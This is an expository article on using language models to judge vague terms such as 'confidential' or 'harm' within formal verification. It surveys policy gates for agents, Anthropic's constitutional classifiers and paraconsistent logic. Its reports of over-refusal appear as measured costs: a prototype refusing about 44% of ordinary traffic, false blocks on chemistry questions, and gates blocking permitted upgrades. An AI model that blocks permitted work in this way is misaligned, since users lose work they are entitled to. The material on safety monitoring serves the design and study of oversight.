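# Language models as judges of vague terms in formal verification

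## Vague terms and what a formal proof needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system obeys a rule. Engineers apply it to processor designs, railway signalling and flight software, where ordinary testing would leave too many situations untried. They have to write the rule in a formal language, where every statement has an exact meaning, because the program that does the checking cannot resolve ambiguity. This is fairly easy for "two trains never occupy the same stretch of track", but much harder for "the system never causes harm" or "the assistant never discloses confidential information", since nobody has an exact definition of harm or confidentiality. Some researchers therefore propose using a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to decide whether the vague term applies in each case, and using formal logic for the rest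 of the verification.

### What the proof takes as given

A specification is the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email, under the rule that the agent may not send confidential information to an outside party without a manager's approval. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, the rule becomes

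G((send(m) ∧ confidential(m)) → approved(m))

Here, m stands for any message, send(m) means "the agent is sending m to an outside party", confidential(m) means "m contains confidential information", and approved(m) means "a manager has approved sending m". The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and the G in front, for "globally", means "at every moment". The whole line means that, at every moment, if the agent is sending any confidential message to an outside party, then a manager has approved sending it.

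The three short expressions are atoms, the smallest statements in a specification that are true or false of a case. An interpretation assigns a truth value to each atom, and from it we can calculate whether the whole formula is true. Three atoms allow eight combinations for one message at one moment, and the rule fails only when send and confidential are true and approved is false. Logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, so an unsent message cannot break the rule. The verifier is the program that checks or proves that the system's behaviour satisfies the specification.

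That calculation does not show whether message 14 is confidential. A proof establishes that a conclusion holds if its premises do, and the truth values of the atoms come from outside the proof. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point about judges in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He wrote that logic determines only what follows once somebody has given a term a certain interpretation: "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars".

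Two of the three atoms are easy to evaluate. The mail server logs every outgoing message with its recipient, and the approval system records each time a manager agrees, so a program can read both. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether a contractor with a company address is an outside party, but they only have to decide once, and the program can apply the decision from then on. No log records whether a message is confidential. That depends on what the message means, who already knows it, and what a stranger could do with it.

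Under the formula, the missing column matters only when the agent sent the message without a manager's approval. If the agent did not send it, or a manager approved it, the rule holds whatever the message contains. Otherwise, the formula is true exactly when confidential(m) is false, so the verdict depends entirely on whether the message is classified as confidential. When a language model or other neural network makes that classification in each case, "confidential" is a judged predicate.

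Harm presents the same obstacle as confidentiality. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems that come with proofs of safety. A ban on actions that cause harm becomes a formal specification once "harm" and "cause" have formal definitions, but the researchers accept that neither term is easy to formalise in general.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

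Words are hard to define formally for different reasons. The simplest is ambiguity, where a word has two meanings. In many offices "confidential" can mean either "carries the label Confidential" or "would betray a trust if it got out". A lunch menu stamped by mistake is confidential only in the first sense, while an unlabelled note about a client's illness is confidential in the second. Ambiguity is easy to fix, since whoever writes the specification can pick one sense or write a separate atom for each.

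A vague word still has borderline cases after the author has picked one of its senses. If a client's quarterly results come out next week, the exact profit figure is confidential in the sense that concerns trust, but the remark that the client's receptionist seemed cheerful is not. Between these are "profit is up by about a tenth", "they will beat last year" and "a decent quarter, I hear", and nobody can say exactly where in this series confidentiality stops. The word's extension, the set of cases it applies to, has no sharp boundary, though a stricter definition could give it one.

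Open texture is the possibility that a case will arise that a term's definition does not settle, however carefully it was written. Suppose the company's lawyers write the stricter definition, under which information is confidential if it comes from a client's file and the client has not published it. The agent then sends a supplier a small statistical model that it has fitted to the client files. The message is a list of numbers, none of which appears in any file, but a skilled person could use them to recover some of the entries. The lawyers never considered whether such information "comes from" the files, and neither their definition nor earlier use of those words settles the question.

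Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, introduced the idea of open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability" to argue against a crude verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. Under that doctrine, a list of checks should settle whether "There is a cat next door" is true. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes at length the passages in which Waismann imagines making such checks. We look at the creature, pat it and make it purr, but later it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Waismann asks whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) sets out his two-step explanation: we cannot verify the statement conclusively because we cannot define its terms completely,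 and we cannot define them completely because no description of the empirical world is ever complete.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness by whether it can be remedied. "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot", he wrote. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate how vagueness can be remedied with "tall", which people could agree to apply to any man of 1.835 metres or more. They define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P holds of a. Ogleznev notes that Waismann held logical and mathematical concepts to be free of open texture. This partly explains why formal verification could do without the notion for so long, since atoms such as "the counter is greater than zero" leave no room for an unexpected new kind of number.

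Philosophers disagree about how far open texture extends. Many hold, with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that words like "gold" refer to kinds that exist in nature independently of what we say, so later science will settle the odd cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics. It would not help with "confidential", since science will not discover where confidentiality ends. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, makes a more relevant complaint, that Waismann does not properly separate semantic points from epistemic ones. When it is unclear whether a word applies, there may be no fact of the matter, or there may be a fact that we do not know. A human or artificial judge can be mistaken about an unknown fact, but it is much less clear what a mistake would be if there is no fact.

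### Vehicles in the park

Laws have used vague terms for centuries, and the standard example is still the one in Hart's 1958 article, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds this core. A judge cannot settle those cases by deduction, so someone has to decide whether the rule applies and take responsibility for that decision.

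Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, argued that a longer and more careful rule would not remove the penumbra of unclear cases, and should not. Human rule-makers do not know all the combinations of circumstances that the future will bring, so their own aims are partly unformed. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles. The people who made the rule had decided that peace and quiet was worth the exclusion of cars and buses, but they had never weighed it against the pleasure of children in toy cars. Better wording could not capture their intention about toy cars, because they had not formed one. Whoever settles the case makes the aim of the rule more definite than it was. The company with the fitted statistical model is in the same position, because it has not yet decided how much useful work with client data it would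 give up to avoid a small risk of exposure.

Hart adds that canons of interpretation, the guidelines lawyers use to read statutes, can reduce these doubts but not end them, because the canons also contain general words that need interpretation. Written instructions telling a language model what counts as confidential have the same limitation.

Most of Hart's cases are easier to foresee than Waismann's, since everyone who drafts a park rule knows that bicycles exist and could mention them. But the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in a 1958 reply to Hart, challenged the core of clear cases. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes his example of a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought that we could not know whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for.

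The email rule faces a case like Fuller's war memorial when the agent sends a client a copy of the client's own tax file. The client is an outside party and the file is confidential on any definition, yet the message does none of the harm that the rule exists to prevent. If Fuller is right, a judge that looks only at the text of m will go wrong on plain cases as well as borderline ones. The notation already has this weakness, because confidential(m) takes only the message as input and not the recipient.

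### Ways to avoid a judged predicate

An author who would rather not depend on a judge has several options, the most familiar of which is to replace the vague word with a number. UT Austin's *Taming Vagueness in Formal Applications*, a teaching text in logic, rejects "the line must shut down if the machine gets hot" as a specification and accepts a version in which the line shuts down when the internal temperature of the compressor exceeds 150 °F. A thermometer can determine whether that atom is true. The drawback is clearer in the text's other example, a rule that only rich people may invest in a certain fund. "Rich" could mean a net worth above $10 million, a net worth above $100 million, or an income above $1 million a year. The rule's author could have meant any of these, and a proof about one has no bearing on the others. For the email rule, a threshold might count a message as confidential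 if it shares more than twenty consecutive words with a client file. This would stop a message that quotes a standard disclaimer, which is a false block (a verdict against a case the rule allows). It would also let through a faithful paraphrase of a client's secrets, which is a false pass (a verdict in favour of a case the rule forbids).

A stricter proxy accepts false blocks in order to be rid of false passes. Let proxy(m) be some condition that a program can test, such as "the agent has opened a client file since it last started afresh". If every confidential message satisfies the proxy, then a proof of

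G((send(m) ∧ proxy(m)) → approved(m))

is a proof of the original rule too, because a message that is sent and confidential is also sent and covered by the proxy, and so has approval. The logic is sound. The weak point is the premise that the proxy covers everything confidential, which contains the vague word and which nobody can therefore prove in the formal language. (The agent might learn a secret from an incoming email and never open a file.) Only a proxy that is true of every message escapes the difficulty, and it turns the rule into G(send(m) → approved(m)): a manager approves everything. Proxies picked with less care fail in both directions. Hart describes a judge who fixes on three features of the ordinary car, that it runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and treats them as the meaning of "vehicle" everywhere. The judge must then ban the electric toy car and admit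 the bicycle.

Sometimes a specification can avoid the vague word by stating a property of the whole system. The designers of a self-driving car need not define "pedestrian" for the camera software if they can require that the car never comes within a metre of any object while moving. Distance is measurable, and the requirement is close to what people care about. But a proof about outcomes needs a mathematical model of the surroundings to determine what the system's actions lead to. Dalrymple and colleagues make such a world model one of the basic parts of their scheme for this reason. Stating an outcome helps little with the email rule. The nearest outcome is something like "no client suffers because an outsider learned what the agent knew", which requires a model of the outsiders, and "suffers" is no clearer than "confidential".

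The remaining option is to ask a person. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a program that does this. In two months of 1983, without legal help, Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the 1981 act that defines British citizenship into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each rule has the form "A if B and C and …". To determine whether Peter is a British citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions, replacing each legal concept with the simpler ones that define it, until it reaches conditions for which it has no rule. It then prompts the user for the missing facts, such as when Peter was born, whether he was born in the United Kingdom and who his father is.

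The act's lowest-level conditions, however, also include phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumes that these apply, without trying to decide whether they do, and includes the assumption in its answer: Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character. Where the act gives a minister discretion, Sergot and colleagues wrote a separate rule with the extra condition that the minister so decides. Treating the email rule the same way would give "this run obeyed the rule, if message 14 was not confidential". That result is accurate, but it leaves the reader the hard part, which is deciding whether message 14 was confidential.

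The translation did not protect the act from unforeseen cases either. Under the act, an abandoned newborn counts as a citizen unless someone shows that the child does not qualify. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the parents might turn up later and prove to be neither citizens nor settled in the country, and the earlier conclusion would then have to be withdrawn. The act had no provision for this, and its drafters seem not to have thought of it. The team also conceded that, while a theorem must follow rigorously from its axioms, no equally rigorous method can justify the axioms. They arrived at theirs by trial and error.

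Asking a person is reasonable for citizenship, where a case may depend on a handful of questions. But if an agent writes thousands of emails a day, someone would have to rule on every outgoing message that lacks approval, which is nearly as much work as having a manager approve them all. The 1986 program could take a condition's truth value from another rule, a stored record, a calculation, the user or an outside expert, and the deduction ran the same way each time. A language model can be one more such source.

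## Three roles for the model: translator, judge of one term, judge of the whole rule

A language model that only supplies the truth value of "confidential" has a small part in enforcing the email rule. Some designs have the model write the formula, and others have it decide directly whether the agent broke the rule. The model's role determines how much of the rule stays in a form that a program can prove things about.

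### Where a model can enter a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues build their safety guarantees from a specification, a verifier and a world model. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right. For the email agent, that model would describe what the mail server does with each command. The verifier can provide a full proof, but an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification also counts as a guarantee.

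Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of specification on a rough scale from Level 0 to Level 7, according to how much safety each would give if implemented successfully. The last column of the table below applies their levels to the email rule.

| Level | Kind of specification | The email rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company trusts the agent |
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions and preferences | Staff read some emails and say whether they look acceptable |
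| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A language model reads the English rule and applies it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No message to an outside address has an attachment from the client folder |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components for some human concepts | The formula, with a network that decides confidential(m) |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI system writes and people audit | A model drafts a definition of "confidential" in small pieces, and lawyers check each one |
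| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts write a complete formal definition of confidentiality |
| 7 | An encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The email rule follows from the encoding |

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. At Level 2, a black box interprets the entire rule, so the verifier has no formula to work on. Level 4 keeps the formula and uses a network only for the concepts that are hard to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a logic can include neural networks as predicates, so a system can learn from data what a concept means. A network used this way is a specification network. Level 4 ranks above the hand-written rules of Level 3, presumably because it can cover concepts nobody knows how to define. But this ranking assumes that the network works.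 If it misses one in ten client secrets, a modest Level 3 rule that works may well be safer.

The three roles differ in what the model receives and what it returns. Write r for the text of a rule, φ for a formula and c for a case, such as one message with its log entries:

- translator: translate(r) = φ
- judge of one term: judge(c) = true or false, for a single atom in φ
- judge of the whole rule: decide(r, c) = allowed or forbidden

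The translator runs once, before the agent sends anything, and an ordinary program then applies φ to each case. A judge, whether of one term or of the whole rule, runs on every case that needs a judgment.

Suppose message 14 tells a supplier that a client "will beat last year", and no manager approved it. A translator wrote the formula last month, using whatever the mail system records. If the formula defines a confidential message as one labelled "Confidential", message 14 goes out because it has no label. A judge of one term reads the message and returns true for confidential(m). The program then finds in the logs that approval is missing and derives that the rule forbids sending the message. A judge of the whole rule takes the English rule, the message and the logs together and returns "forbidden". This answer may be right, but the model also had to detect the missing approval itself.

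The judge of the whole rule belongs at Level 2 on the scale, and the judge of one term belongs at Level 4. A translator's output could reach Level 5 if people audit every part.

### Translating the rule once

Translation works best for rules whose terms a program can already check. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written policies for customer-service agents into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. A tool call is an agent's request to another program, such as a booking system, with named fields for details like the reservation number. Each rule lists the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks the call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks the call until its condition holds.

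The language model only extracts candidate rules from the text. It does this five times, and a majority vote decides which rules to keep. The model must choose each rule's conditions from a fixed vocabulary of 34, covering three customer-service domains, and a person has prepared a small program in advance to evaluate each condition. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the compiler produces a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool whenever the reservation is in basic economy. Applying a rule takes a few millionths of a second and doesn't require a language model.

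Many of the raw translations were unusable. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline (36.7%) and 7 of 53 for a retailer (13.2%). One retail candidate required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any of them. Eight airline candidates depended on a field that the guarded tool does not have. NOMOS finds such defects by comparing names in the rule with names in the tools' published descriptions, then repairs or rejects the rule. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked.

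With the gate's checks on, the share of calls that broke policy, among those that changed something, fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a different set of rules, which they had written by hand. The airline agent made only a third as many changes as before because the gate refused so many, but it completed more of its tasks.

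Yu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the structural checks tests meaning, so a rule can pass them all even if its condition means something different from the policy sentence. For example, the airline's policy lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the basic-economy rule blocks this upgrade too, which is a false block.

A program works less well for a vaguer term. The team wrote a banking policy that lets the agent make only changes that the account holder asked for. The program that checks "asked for" counts a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the transaction history. It counts most other changes as requested if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay". Yu and colleagues call this check shallow because it establishes that the user asked for some change, but not which one.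 In a travel-booking test, the check also wrongly blocked the agent after a user asked it to "add an event", because the program did not recognise the wording as a request.

The pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) gives the model more freedom. It writes rules in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for stating who may do what in a software system. One language model drafts the rules, and then two critics examine them. The "hard" critic is a conventional program that looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic is another language model, which compares the draft with the original text. The drafting model revises until the rules pass. Only the soft critic checks whether the rules mean the same as the original text, and its approval does not prove that they do.

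They tried the pipeline on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Many of the vague rules are missing from the resulting Cedar files, including one about summarising patient information instead of copying out full records and one about refusing requests unrelated to care. According to comments in the files, enforcing these rules would take a classifier that judges the agent's text.

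Other vague rules became proxies. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on asking for more than 50 results at once, which lets an agent that needs one result fetch forty but stops an agent with a good reason to fetch sixty. The rule that the agent may use health information only for patient care became a check that the request's "purpose" field, if it has one, contains exactly the words "patient care". Any agent that fills in those words passes, whatever it does with the information. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in warning that a proxy may follow the real concept closely in normal use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

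Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the rules. The rules stopped 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record, depending on the test condition. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence of broad coverage, but they did not measure whether an agent could still do its work. Rules that prevent almost all writing would score just as well.

A translator can also leave the vague atom in place. Given the email rule, it could return the original formula with confidential(m) still in it, much as the 1986 citizenship program kept "good character" as a condition. That translation is faithful, but nobody can run it until something evaluates the atom. NOMOS rejects conditions outside its vocabulary, so a rule about confidential messages would go unenforced unless somebody had first written a program for "confidential". Yu and colleagues describe another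 system, VeriGuard, that verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model at each check to match the agent's data to the terms in the code. If one of those terms is vague, the model also judges whether it applies, and the verification doesn't cover that judgment.

### Judging the whole rule

The most direct alternative is to give a language model the policy and the case and ask for a verdict. Yu and colleagues built such a judge for comparison, modelled on an earlier system, PolicyGuard. It read the full dialogue before the agent made any call that would change something. Agents completed about as many airline tasks as they did under NOMOS, but the simulations took 74% longer, and the judge made 347 model calls over 250 runs.

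In another test of such a judge, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, the conversation and the relevant policy clauses for 159 calls, and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the records showed that the model was wrong about the facts. For instance, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The hand-written rules were wrong in 3 cases, and 1 remained unresolved. The other 43 depended on how one reads the policy, such as whether a single "yes" from the customer covers several changes. The sample deliberately included many violations, so these proportions are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Still, many of the model's errors involved matters like dates, which a program can compute exactly.

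Developers can also train a network for the job. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are networks that block certain content on its way into or out of a language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content written in ordinary language. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

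A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes large numbers of requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals from the answers. To make the collection more varied, the team translates and rewords the examples and adds harmless texts from other sources. The result is a large set of texts, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless".

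The team uses the set to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing, so it estimates after every token (a short piece of text) whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with label y, where y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, training minimises

L = λ·L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first T′ tokens)), summed over T′ = 1, …, T

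p is the classifier's estimate, after T′ tokens, of the probability that the full answer is harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p moves away from the correct label y. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which steadies training, and λ sets its weight. The constitution affects the classifier only through the choice of texts and their labels.

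Someone still has to choose the threshold, the estimate at which the system blocks an answer. Sharma and colleagues searched for thresholds that caught as many forbidden exchanges as possible while keeping false blocks on ordinary conversations under set limits. The threshold partly determines what the system forbids, because a lower one blocks more borderline texts under the same constitution. Their early prototype, which prioritized catching forbidden content, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

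The improved 2025 version was far less strict. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference Anthropic says was not statistically significant. It required 23.7% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a successor that flagged 0.05% of traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that figure comes from one month of use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the successor requires about 1% more computing. Testers also tried at length to defeat both versions, and the newer one held up better.

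The drop in refusals is probably real, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The 2025 figure is an increase over a model without classifiers, while the 2026 figure is the share of traffic that the classifiers flagged in a trial alongside the live service. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a 40-fold reduction in computing, but this is relative to their own intermediate design, which used about 50% more computing than the older kind of system.

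Most of the saving comes from working in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the internal activations of the guarded model, the numbers it computes anyway while writing an answer. In its simplest form the probe calculates

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Only exchanges that the probe finds suspicious go on to a larger classifier. That classifier considers each answer together with the request, since an answer can mean something different once one knows the question.

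Averages over all traffic also hide how classifiers perform near the rule's boundary, because most conversations are far from it. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 classifiers blocked 3.4% of users' chemistry-related questions, in addition to those the model itself refused. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general academic test and 26% of those in a much harder one. The team attributes this to the classifier's limited ability to handle advanced chemistry and found that larger classifiers generally did better.

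### What becomes of the written text

After training, the 2025 request classifier no longer receives the constitution. The long list of permitted and forbidden categories affects its output only through what the network has already learned. Its input is the conversation inside a short fixed prompt, which contains two criteria and an instruction to use its "best judgment". One criterion is whether anything in the conversation gives or requests information that could be useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons, and the other concerns coded communication. The wording of this prompt is itself vague. The 2026 probe has no text to apply, only the learned numbers W and b.

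As Sharma and colleagues say, people can understand the classifiers' intended behaviour by reading the constitution. The text also strongly affects the classifiers through the examples generated from it. When the team left out the examples based on the list of permitted content, the classifiers became much worse at catching forbidden content without wrongly blocking more permitted content.

A classifier's behaviour also depends on things the constitution does not mention. Classifiers worked best when the team started from a model with no earlier safety training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that other models retain a different definition of harm from that training, for example one that counts all talk of explosives as harmful, when this constitution covers only chemical weapons. Two classifiers trained from the same text can therefore classify the same input differently.

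If Anthropic changed a sentence in the constitution, the system would keep enforcing the old rule until someone generated new examples and retrained the classifiers. To find out whether the system forbids a text near the boundary, one has to run the system on it.

### Judging one term

A judge of one term is a model that answers a single yes-or-no question inside a rule that people have written out in logic. If J(m) is the model's answer to "is message m confidential?", the system enforces

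G((send(m) ∧ J(m)) → approved(m))

The verdict depends on confidentiality only for unapproved messages, so the program can call the model for those alone. If the agent has 1,000 messages for outside parties and managers have approved 700, the program calls the model for the remaining 300. A model judging the whole rule would have to consider all 1,000 and could overlook an approval recorded in the log. The error about the 24-hour window could not happen here either, as long as the rule's author left the dates to the program.

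The logic can also connect one rule to another. Suppose the company's system guarantees that every approved message goes into an archive. It follows that every confidential message the agent sends to an outside party is archived. The proof works for any meaning of "confidential", as long as the word means the same in both places. Using a separate whole-rule judge for each requirement doesn't ensure this, since one judge might treat message 14 as confidential and another might not.

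The advantage of a judge of the whole rule is that it can consider the rule's purpose and let the agent send a client the client's own tax file. A judge of one term gives the same result only if whoever writes the rule thinks beforehand to replace the atom with confidential(m, recipient). But a judge allowed to excuse harmless breaches may also excuse harmful ones, and no formula limits which breaches it excuses.

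For some terms, it is hard even to say what a correct judgement would be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a predicate such as "harm" might depend on how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Nobody can look up that judgement to check the network against it. They also note that whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world, so a judge of "harmful" has to predict consequences as well as classify them. Different models may also judge the same case differently.

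Judging a single term helps more when more of the rule lies outside that term. The email rule has a recipient, an approval and an order of events, all of which logic can handle. "Never produce harmful text" has almost nothing besides the vague word. If it is written as G(¬harmful(o)), where ¬ means "not" and o is any output, the program only has to block whatever the judge labels harmful. For such a rule, judging the one term is nearly the same as judging the whole rule. To make more use of logic, designers must first break "harmful" into smaller questions.

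The roles can be combined. A translator might write the formula, people might check it, and a judge might then decide whether the one atom that no program can evaluate is true. The table lists each role separately.

| Role of the model | What people can inspect | What a program can prove | How people change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | The whole formula, and the program that evaluates each atom | That behaviour satisfies the formula, but not that the formula matches the written rule | Edit the formula, or edit the text and translate it again |
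| Judge of one term | The formula, the judge's instructions or training examples, and its verdicts on particular cases | That behaviour satisfies the formula given the judge's verdicts, but not that the verdicts are right | Edit the logic and leave the judge alone; to change the term, give the judge new instructions or retrain it |
| Judge of the whole rule | The written rule and the verdicts on particular cases | Facts about the surrounding program, such as that it blocks everything the judge forbids | Edit the prompt; for a trained classifier, edit the text, generate new examples, retrain and reset the thresholds |

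## Logical reasoning from a model's verdicts

A language model judges a single term by answering yes or no, and the rest of the reasoning can use ordinary logic. But the model may contradict itself. For example, it may confirm that message 14 is confidential when prompted to, and then confirm the opposite when prompted to do that. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara et al., 2025) gives a method for running formal proofs with such a judge. The language model supplies the interpretation, so the program queries it whenever it needs the value of an atom. The method uses a logic that limits the effect of contradictory answers.

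### Two questions about each atom

The program asks the model two questions in separate prompts. One asks whether the statement is correct, and the model must end its reply with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". The other asks whether anything refutes the statement, and the model must end its reply with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". The program asks each question three times and takes the majority answer.

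The result is a pair ⟨u, v⟩, where u records whether the model could verify the statement and v records whether it could refute it. Each is t for yes, f for no, or e for undefined, which covers failed calls and replies that contain neither phrase. That makes nine possible pairs, but e never came up in the team's experiments, so four outcomes matter in practice. Emails about a client whose results come out next week could produce all of them:

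- ⟨t, f⟩, **true**: the message gives the exact profit figure. The model verifies that it is confidential and cannot refute it.
- ⟨f, t⟩, **false**: the message remarks that the client's receptionist seemed cheerful. The model cannot verify that this is confidential and can refute it.
- ⟨t, t⟩, **both**: the message says that the client "will beat last year". When the prompt asks for verification, the model points out that the results are unpublished. When it asks for refutation, the model points out that the remark gives no figures.
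- ⟨f, f⟩, **neither**: the message reads "K-17 goes ahead on Monday". The model has no idea what K-17 is, so it can do neither.

The program has to give the model the text of the message. Allen and colleagues mostly passed the model only the formula, such as Nonaddictive(valium), which works because the model's training data contains a lot about Valium. They warn that a name like "compound7" would produce "neither", and "message 14" is just as uninformative.

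A verdict of "neither" can also come from an unclear word. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, the model could neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America took place in 1492, which they call a gap in the model's knowledge. Yet its replies mention the Norse explorers and the indigenous peoples who arrived earlier, so it does not seem to have lacked the relevant history. It was unclear whether "discovery" means discovery by Europeans. The pair ⟨f, f⟩ does not distinguish a fact we do not know from a question that has no settled answer, a distinction Ben-Yami accuses Waismann of blurring.

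### Why a contradiction does not spread

The verdict "both" can't be used in classical logic, where a contradiction proves everything. *Paraconsistent Logics*, an encyclopedia article, gives a simple argument for this that dates from the twelfth century. Suppose the program has accepted both "message 14 is confidential" and "message 14 is not confidential". It can infer "either message 14 is not confidential, or a manager approved it" from the second statement, since an "or" statement is true whenever one half is. But the program has also accepted that message 14 is confidential, which rules out the first half, so it concludes that a manager approved the message.

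No manager approved the message. The same steps would prove that a manager approved every message the agent has sent, so a single muddled verdict would make the email rule useless.

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it does not prove everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes one practical motive, from the logician Nuel Belnap. A computer that collects information from several sources will sometimes store contradictions, and no general method can find them all. The computer should still give sensible answers about everything else.

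Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic called AC, for "analytic containment". When every value is t or f, its rules for pairs are easy to state:

- "not A" swaps the two values of A
- "A and B" is verified if both parts are verified, and refuted if at least one part is refuted
- "A or B" is verified if at least one part is verified, and refuted if both parts are refuted

A conclusion follows from some premises if every interpretation that verifies all the premises also verifies the conclusion. Under this definition, the medieval argument fails. Let confidential(14) be ⟨t, t⟩, so that its negation is also ⟨t, t⟩, and let approved(14) be ⟨f, t⟩. The "or" statement is then ⟨t, t⟩. All the premises are verified, but the conclusion, approved(14), is not. The argument goes wrong when it rules out one half of the "or" statement because the negation of that half is true, since in this logic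 a statement and its negation can both be verified.

Giving up that step is a drawback because people use it all the time. For example, "This file is either public or confidential, and it is not public, so it is confidential" is no longer a valid argument, because it can fail when the judge returns "both" (true and false) for "public".

AC has no sign for "at every moment" and no arrow, so the email rule needs rewriting for one message at one moment:

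¬(send(m) ∧ confidential(m)) ∨ approved(m)

The agent is sending message 14, so send is ⟨t, f⟩. No manager approved it, so approved is ⟨f, t⟩. If the judge returns ⟨u, v⟩ for confidential, the value of the rule is

- send ∧ confidential = ⟨t ∧ u, f ∨ v⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩
- ¬(send ∧ confidential) = ⟨v, u⟩
- ¬(send ∧ confidential) ∨ approved = ⟨v ∨ f, u ∧ t⟩ = ⟨v, u⟩

So the judge's pair enters the rule with its two values swapped. If a manager had approved the message, the last line would be ⟨v ∨ t, u ∧ f⟩, which is ⟨t, f⟩ whichever of the four outcomes the judge returned.

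Somebody still has to decide what the mail system does with the logic's result. One gate might send a message unless the rule is refuted, while another might send it only if the rule is verified. The two gates agree when the judge gives a definite answer, but if the result is "both", only the second sends the message, and if it is "neither", only the first does.

| confidential(14) | The rule for message 14 | Gate that sends unless the rule is refuted | Gate that sends only if the rule is verified |
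|---|---|---|---|
| True ⟨t, f⟩ | False ⟨f, t⟩ | Blocks | Blocks |
| False ⟨f, t⟩ | True ⟨t, f⟩ | Sends | Sends |
| Both ⟨t, t⟩ | Both ⟨t, t⟩ | Blocks | Sends |
| Neither ⟨f, f⟩ | Neither ⟨f, f⟩ | Sends | Blocks |

A cautious company would require both conditions and send every other case to a person. This matters for borderline cases, because philosophers disagree about how to classify them. For example, "Profit is up by about a tenth" is confidential on some reasonable ways of making "confidential" precise and not on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one theory on which the claim that it is confidential is neither true nor false, and a mirror-image theory on which the claim is both.

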